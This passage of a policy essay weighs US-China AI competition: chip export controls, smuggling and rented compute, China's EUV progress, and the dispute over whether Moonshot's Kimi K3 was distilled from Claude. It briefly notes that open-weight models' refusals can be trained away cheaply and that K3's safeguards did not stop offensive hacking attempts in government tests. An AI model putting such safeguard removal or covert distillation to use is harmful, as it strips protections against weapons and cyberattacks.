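Nobody can observe *s* directly, because we can't see what China would have done if it had kept its access to Nvidia. But if Huawei came close to Nvidia in both quality and volume soon after the controls tightened, that would clearly support Friedberg's January argument. If Chinese laboratories had money but couldn't buy enough chips, that would clearly support Amodei's.

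### Huawei against Nvidia

The 910C's rated computing speed is about four-fifths of an H200's and about a third of a B200's. Huawei can make up some of the difference by linking more chips together, but this uses more electricity. Making enough chips is the harder problem. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg's reporting that September implied output of about 300,000 910Cs for the year, with 600,000 planned for 2026.

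Part of Huawei's early supply was made in Taiwan despite the controls, though it looked like Chinese substitution. Sacks said in April 2025 that TSMC had made about three million dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, that ended up in Huawei's Ascend line. TSMC said it had thought they were for another customer. Each 910C contains two dies, so that was enough for up to 1.5 million chips, or several years of output at Kessler's rate.

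By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. These figures come from a congressional report described in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). If each approved chip is counted as an H200, together they would have more than five times the raw computing power of Kessler's maximum for Huawei in 2025. The approved chips were not necessarily sold, though, and many never reached mainland China.

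The most revealing evidence is the chips waiting in Hong Kong, which together can do about a quarter more arithmetic than all the 910Cs Huawei planned to make in 2026. Beijing was holding them back while Chinese companies were short of computing power. It evidently believes that imports would take business from its own chipmakers, which is what Huang, and Friedberg in January, would have predicted. But Beijing is also willing to keep Nvidia out on its own, so an American ban on the H200 may change little, and the controls on newer chips and on chipmaking machines probably matter more.

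DeepSeek and Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, are now shorter of computing power than of money, according to Leong (2026) in *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*. Amodei would have predicted this shortage, though Beijing's import policy caused some of it.

### Singapore, smuggling and rented chips

In January 2025, Palihapitiya relayed a claim that DeepSeek was getting Nvidia chips through shell companies in Singapore. He said up to a quarter of Nvidia's revenue came from Singapore, yet the country's hundred or so data centres used only 876 megawatts. He added that nobody knew where the chips ended up.

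Friedberg's evidence shows that most of the chips weren't in Singapore. Nvidia didn't dispute this, and said in its annual report that customers used Singapore for invoicing and that it shipped less than 2% of its sales there. In April Friedberg went further, saying that 47% of Nvidia's revenue went to China and "Chinese related countries". That matches the combined share of China, Singapore and Taiwan in Nvidia's accounts. But Taiwanese factories build servers for American customers, so the figure greatly overstates what could have reached China.

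Still, he was right that Singapore deserved a closer look. American investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). According to The Long Game Podcast's *The Question Jensen Huang Brings Back to Washington* (2026), Huang resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, was rehired 11 days later at the president's request, and had to testify in Congress in early December.

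Leong mentions a $7.5 billion gap in chips that points to middlemen other than Megaspeed. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be 250,000 chips, more than Kessler thought Huawei could make in a year. It isn't clear that all of them went to China. If they did, Amodei overestimated how hard large-scale smuggling is, although 250,000 is well short of millions.

Chinese companies also had the simpler option of renting computing power abroad. Megaspeed rents it out from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and rules on shipping chips didn't stop Chinese customers from using those chips over the internet. BIS (2026) issued the November rule to close this route. Data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies must now identify the end users, and sellers face extra licensing requirements for five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia.

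The loophole means that Chinese laboratories built their good models under leaky controls, so their success is weaker evidence than it seems of how they would do under tight ones. But the leaks also support Mueller's objection that controls on computing can't work without spreading to more and more of the digital economy. Controls that began with chip shipments have already expanded to cover who may log in to a data centre in Malaysia.

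### China's progress on EUV

The physics explains why the ban on EUV machines matters so much. The narrowest line that a lithography machine can print in a single pass is roughly

width = *k* × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and *k* depends on the process. With *k* at 0.3, the best older machines can print lines about 43 nanometres wide, using 193-nanometre light and an aperture of 1.35. An EUV machine uses 13.5-nanometre light and, with an aperture of 0.33, can print lines about 12 nanometres wide. Names like "7-nanometre chip" are marketing labels, not measurements of line width. Chipmakers without EUV can print one layer in several slightly shifted passes, but each pass adds cost and another chance of error.

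Friedberg told the April panel that China had put $37 billion into 3-nanometre technology and that it claimed to have developed its own EUV system. He then mentioned the 7-nanometre chip in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone as if it had come from that effort, but the Chinese chipmaker SMIC made the chip with older machines and repeated passes. He did say that Sacks would know better.

His main claim has held up better than his example. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine could generate EUV light but hadn't yet produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took about 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips, though China has the advantage of knowing that the design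 works.

If the 2030 date is right, the ban on EUV machines will have kept China from making chips with them for more than ten years after 2019. That is a long delay in AI, and it is the strongest evidence against the January version of Friedberg's argument. It fits his April version well, since China has kept developing its own machines and the ban has slowed it down.

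## Open and closed models in the contest with China

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's V3. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Before it did, the White House accused the company of copying an American model, and officials discussed how to keep Chinese open-weight models out of American businesses. Friedberg defended open models during the dispute, in the All-In episode of 24 July.

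### The fight over Kimi K3

Parts of the Trump administration had wanted to act for a year, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist that would effectively have cut off American access without a licence. The White House considered requiring companies that hosted Chinese models to guarantee security and accept liability for breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked these plans, but some of those officials had since left the government.

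Sacks, by now an outside adviser, wrote on X that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model, Fable, to build K3 (AFP, *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would consider sanctions. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies then signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic was the most prominent holdout, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

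The administration backed off. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the *New York Times*, attributes the retreat to the industry's outcry. In August the White House settled on a voluntary framework for testing new models that explicitly exempted released open models, though Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes the policy on Chinese models as far from resolved. By mid-October there was still no ban or Entity List action, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

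Congress was moving towards narrower limits. A House bill would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them, and a draft defence bill would place much the same limit on the Pentagon.

### Benchmarking or theft?

Friedberg didn't think learning from a model's outputs was theft. He said it was different from stealing the weights and compared it to benchmarking a competitor's product, as Google did with Yahoo in its early days.

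The technical difference is real. Someone who stole Fable's weights could run Fable, while a developer who distils it can only train another model to make the same answers more likely. For each answer, training reduces

loss = −[log *p*(*t*₁) + log *p*(*t*₂) + … ]

where *p*(*t*₁) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the first token of the answer, and so on. The developer still needs a design, a large model already trained on ordinary text, and a lot of chips.

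But a closer parallel from Google's own history counts against Friedberg. In 2011 Google suspected Microsoft's search engine, Bing, of learning from its results. Its engineers made up about 100 nonsense searches, attached unrelated pages to them, and found that Bing later returned the same pages for a few of them. Google called this copying, while Microsoft said it was only using data on what its customers clicked. Distillation goes beyond benchmarking because a company uses its competitor's answers to catch up, not just to measure how far behind it is.

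The effect of distillation depends on its scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts to hold more than 3.4 million exchanges with its Claude models. It said Moonshot wanted skills such as coding and using software tools, and that account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. If each exchange ran to 5,000 tokens, the total would be 17 billion, about 0.1% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. That is too little to train a large model from scratch, but DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples to teach its small R1 models to reason, so 3.4 million good ones could matter a great deal late in training.

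Those exchanges took place before Fable existed, so they don't support Kratsios's specific charge. Anthropic released Fable on 9 June, five weeks before K3's launch, so Moonshot could have used its answers only at the end of training. That is possible, since Anthropic said another Chinese company, MiniMax, had switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. But researchers quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, pointed to a lack of evidence, and some credited Moonshot's own technical innovations. The public case that Moonshot built K3 from Fable is weak. The case that it distilled Claude at some point is fairly strong, though it rests on records that only Anthropic holds.

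The government's position was closer to Friedberg's than the word "stealing" suggests. Kratsios said legitimate distillation played "a vital role" in open innovation, and objected to covert distillation on an industrial scale. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration was separating small-scale or authorised distillation from distillation that uses fraudulent accounts or breaks a company's terms. If Anthropic's account is accurate, Friedberg could be right about the technique but wrong about Moonshot's conduct, because a company that only wants to benchmark a product doesn't need millions of exchanges under false names.

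The law is less developed than either side implies. American copyright generally doesn't protect machine-written text with no human author, so an AI company's clearest complaint is breach of contract, which is hard to pursue in China. Osmonbekov (2026) notes that export controls didn't cover unauthorised distillation either.

In January 2025 Friedberg had said that China would use stolen intellectual property to build its own chip factories. This doesn't contradict what he said in July 2026, because stolen chip designs are more like stolen weights than like outputs. Both times he reached much the same practical conclusion, that the United States can't rely on stopping China from copying.

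That may be too pessimistic about distillation. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, called it "definitely a technical issue", and in October Anthropic reported that new defences had cut the amount of Claude's reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%, according to Zhou. If other American companies do the same and Chinese models then fall further behind, that will be good evidence that those models relied heavily on distillation, but two months is too short to tell.

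### Enforcing a ban on a file

Friedberg's second argument was that the government would struggle to ban files people had already downloaded, and that trying would raise free-speech problems. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* likewise suggests that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce.

This argument is convincing for individuals but less so for companies, which have auditors, contracts and lawyers and do most of the spending. The government could order cloud providers to stop hosting K3, and most large customers would comply. One source told Axios that the real approach was "slower and more durable" than a ban, combining procurement rules, Entity List threats and public pressure.

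Even then, the government would have to know which models companies were using. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China investigated this for seven months, using documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that Chinese models were widely used across the economy but hard to track, because a developer can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. The draft defence bill is meant to cover such "derivative models", including models trained on a banned model's outputs. Officials would have to prove that a model was derived from a banned one, which is hard to do, as the argument over K3 and Fable shows.

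American case law gives Friedberg's free-speech point some support. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office deliver communist propaganda from abroad only to people who asked for it. But people can't read model weights as they read source code, so a court might treat the weights more like a machine. The government also has much more freedom to decide what its own agencies buy.

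### Netscape, Apache and Firefox

His third argument came from the history of the internet. Netscape sold the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, along with software for running websites. Apache, a free program maintained by volunteers, became the most widely used web server in 1996, and Microsoft gave its own browser away. Netscape published its browser's code in 1998, and that code became the basis of Firefox. Friedberg argued that open software spread value widely. Netscape lost its business, but a new company could put up a website without paying for server software, and companies built on the web became worth far more than Netscape had ever been.

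K3 can play a similar role for a new company, which can adapt the model to its own needs, keep its data in-house and change hosting provider if the price rises. Amodei agrees with much of this. In a statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 27 July, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said his company had never sought to ban them.

The analogy is weaker on maintenance. Anyone with the skill could fix or extend Apache, and people did so for decades. A company with K3's weights can train it further, but can't reproduce it without the training data and an enormous number of chips. If Moonshot stopped publishing new models, its users would keep the old one, but it would soon be out of date. The House Homeland Security Committee says that new Chinese licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing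 has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's best models.

A supply of American open-weight models would solve most of this problem. The committees found that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete at the price and performance customers wanted. Nvidia has put about $800 million into one candidate, Reflection AI, which released its first model in October. That model has 501 billion parameters, less than a fifth of K3's total. Nvidia can afford to support free models because the people who run them need chips, much as Google paid for most of Firefox's development in return for search traffic.

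### Safeguards that users can remove

Unlike a web server, an AI model might also help someone make a biological weapon. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and the owner of a closed model can add filters and close accounts. A person who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can skip the filters and retrain the model until it stops refusing. The House committees estimate that this costs a few thousand dollars in computing. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also says in its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, that users who host the model can circumvent its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist clever prompts.

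Anthropic adds that models distilled from Claude are unlikely to inherit its safeguards. Users may not need to remove K3's safeguards, because British and American government testers found that they didn't prevent the model from attempting offensive hacking.

This is the best argument against letting every open model spread, but not a good one for the ban officials were discussing. Amodei himself says that criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, and that stopping those businesses from using K3 would therefore do nothing about misuse. The House committees cite a series of breaches at South Korean banks in autumn 2026, but an American ban wouldn't have prevented them. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

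Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes making access to the American market depend on passing such tests. This proposal goes further than Friedberg does and would put some pressure on Chinese developers who want American customers. But once Moonshot has published the weights of a model that would fail, anyone can download them, so the tests would work fully only if China applied them too. Amodei accepts this, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

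Amodei and Friedberg therefore both oppose a ban, but they differ on how much openness is worth once a model becomes dangerous. The companies claimed in their letter that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the reverse is at least as likely, especially in biology, where making a vaccine takes far longer than releasing a virus.

### How far behind was Kimi K3?

Sacks said in the July episode that open and closed models could both win, and that China remained about six months behind. If Chinese models trail by a year, open weights mostly spread abilities that the world has had time to adjust to. A gap of only a few weeks would give American companies little time to earn back their costs and defenders little time to prepare.

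K3's first results seemed to erase America's lead. It beat Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The ranking came from Arena, which has people choose the better of two models' answers. On Arena's broader text ranking, K3 finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June.

Government testers got a different picture by giving models long, difficult hacking tasks. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two governments' AI testing institutes first gave K3 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to take full control, while the best models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. The testers then had it attack a simulated company network, a job of 32 steps that would take a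 human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the two most reliable finished six and seven times out of ten. (The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what they could do at most.)

They didn't use K3's results to estimate how many months it trailed American models. Other assessments do estimate the gap in months, usually by finding when an American model first performed about as well. In April, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro across a range of subjects. The British institute looked only at hacking, and Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the institute found the gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. The House committees cite an American developer's claim that by September a newer Zhipu model could build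 complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier.

| Chinese model | What testers compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General ability | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Website design | None |
| Zhipu's September model | Building software attacks | About 5 months |

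Sacks's six-month figure is a reasonable average, though K3 was probably less than six months behind on the everyday work many customers pay for. The committees say the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds in hacking, but their own example implies a lead of about five months. Their stronger point is that even five months may not be safe. The same lag also means a larger gap in ability when progress speeds up. Anthropic hadn't yet announced Mythos Preview six months before K3's launch, so a six-month lag in July 2026 included one of the largest jumps in hacking ability so far.

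### Half the price or a hundredth?

The hosts' figures for K3's price ranged from half to a hundredth of the price of American models. Axios reported that it cost 40% less than Opus 4.8, which is close to the highest of these figures. A hundredth is believable for a small open model compared with the most expensive closed one, but the two would be used for different work.

Even the 40% price gap is only a guide to savings, because a customer's bill also depends on how many tokens the model uses. K3 would lose its whole price advantage if it needed 67% more tokens than Opus to finish a task. A company could run K3 in-house, but at one byte per parameter the model takes up 2.8 terabytes of memory, which requires about 20 Nvidia H200s. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, those chips would cost $1,440 a day regardless of use, so running K3 in-house makes financial sense only for companies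 with plenty of work for it.

A low price also doesn't prove a low cost. The House committees say Chinese developers are running heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing. American developers also lose money, with help from private investors. For Friedberg's argument, a 40% discount is enough to put pressure on prices, but it leaves AI far from free.

### China's long game

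Friedberg also offered an explanation of why China gives its models away. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The United States earns much of its living from knowledge work, such as software, finance and law.
2. Free AI makes that work cheap.
3. The value that remains is in making physical goods, which takes energy and factories.
4. China has far more of both.

Friedberg put electricity capacity at 1 terawatt for the United States and 8 terawatts for China, and factory space at 10 billion square feet for the United States and 200 billion for China. He first described the 8 terawatts as capacity that China was going to have, but then spoke of an eightfold lead as if it already existed.

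China's National Energy Administration counted about 3.9 terawatts of generating capacity at the end of 2025, about three times the roughly 1.3 terawatts in the United States. China added about 0.54 terawatts in 2025 and at that pace would reach 8 terawatts in about 2033. Nearly half of its capacity is wind and solar, which produce well below their maximum most of the time, so China generates only a little over twice as much electricity as the United States.

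Friedberg's figure for American factory space roughly matches the Energy Information Administration's surveys of manufacturers. His Chinese figure is harder to check, and floor space is a poor measure of output. By the World Bank's figures, Chinese manufacturing adds about 1.6 times as much value as American manufacturing. If China had 20 times the floor space, each square foot would produce about a twelfth as much value as in America. China leads in manufacturing and electricity, but by much less than Friedberg's numbers suggest.

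The evidence that Beijing has a strategy for open models is stronger than the evidence that it has the one Friedberg describes. The House Homeland Security Committee quotes a State Council directive to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who wanted cheap exports to create lasting dependence on Chinese technology. Under that plan China eventually makes money from AI itself, whereas in Friedberg's version AI stays cheap and China makes money from everything else. The new licence terms fit the committees' account better. Moonshot may also have simply wanted users, since DeepSeek had shown that giving a model away is an effective way for a little-known company to find them.

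Friedberg's view of the long-term contest with China can be consistent with wanting Chinese models to spread in the United States, because most American knowledge work is for American customers. Suppose a country produces $100 of knowledge work, uses $90 of it and exports $10. If AI halves the price, the producers lose $50, but domestic customers save $45. The country as a whole is $5 worse off, because foreign customers save the other $5. All American exports of services, including tourism, are only about 4% of the economy.

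A ban wouldn't recover even that $5, since foreign customers could still use K3, and it would take away some of the savings at home. So the long game is a poor reason to ban Chinese models, but a better reason to build power stations, factories and American open-weight models. However, the people who lose the $50 are mostly not the ones who save the $45. Friedberg talks about the companies that gained from free software in his Netscape story, and about the workers and companies that would lose from free AI in his China story.
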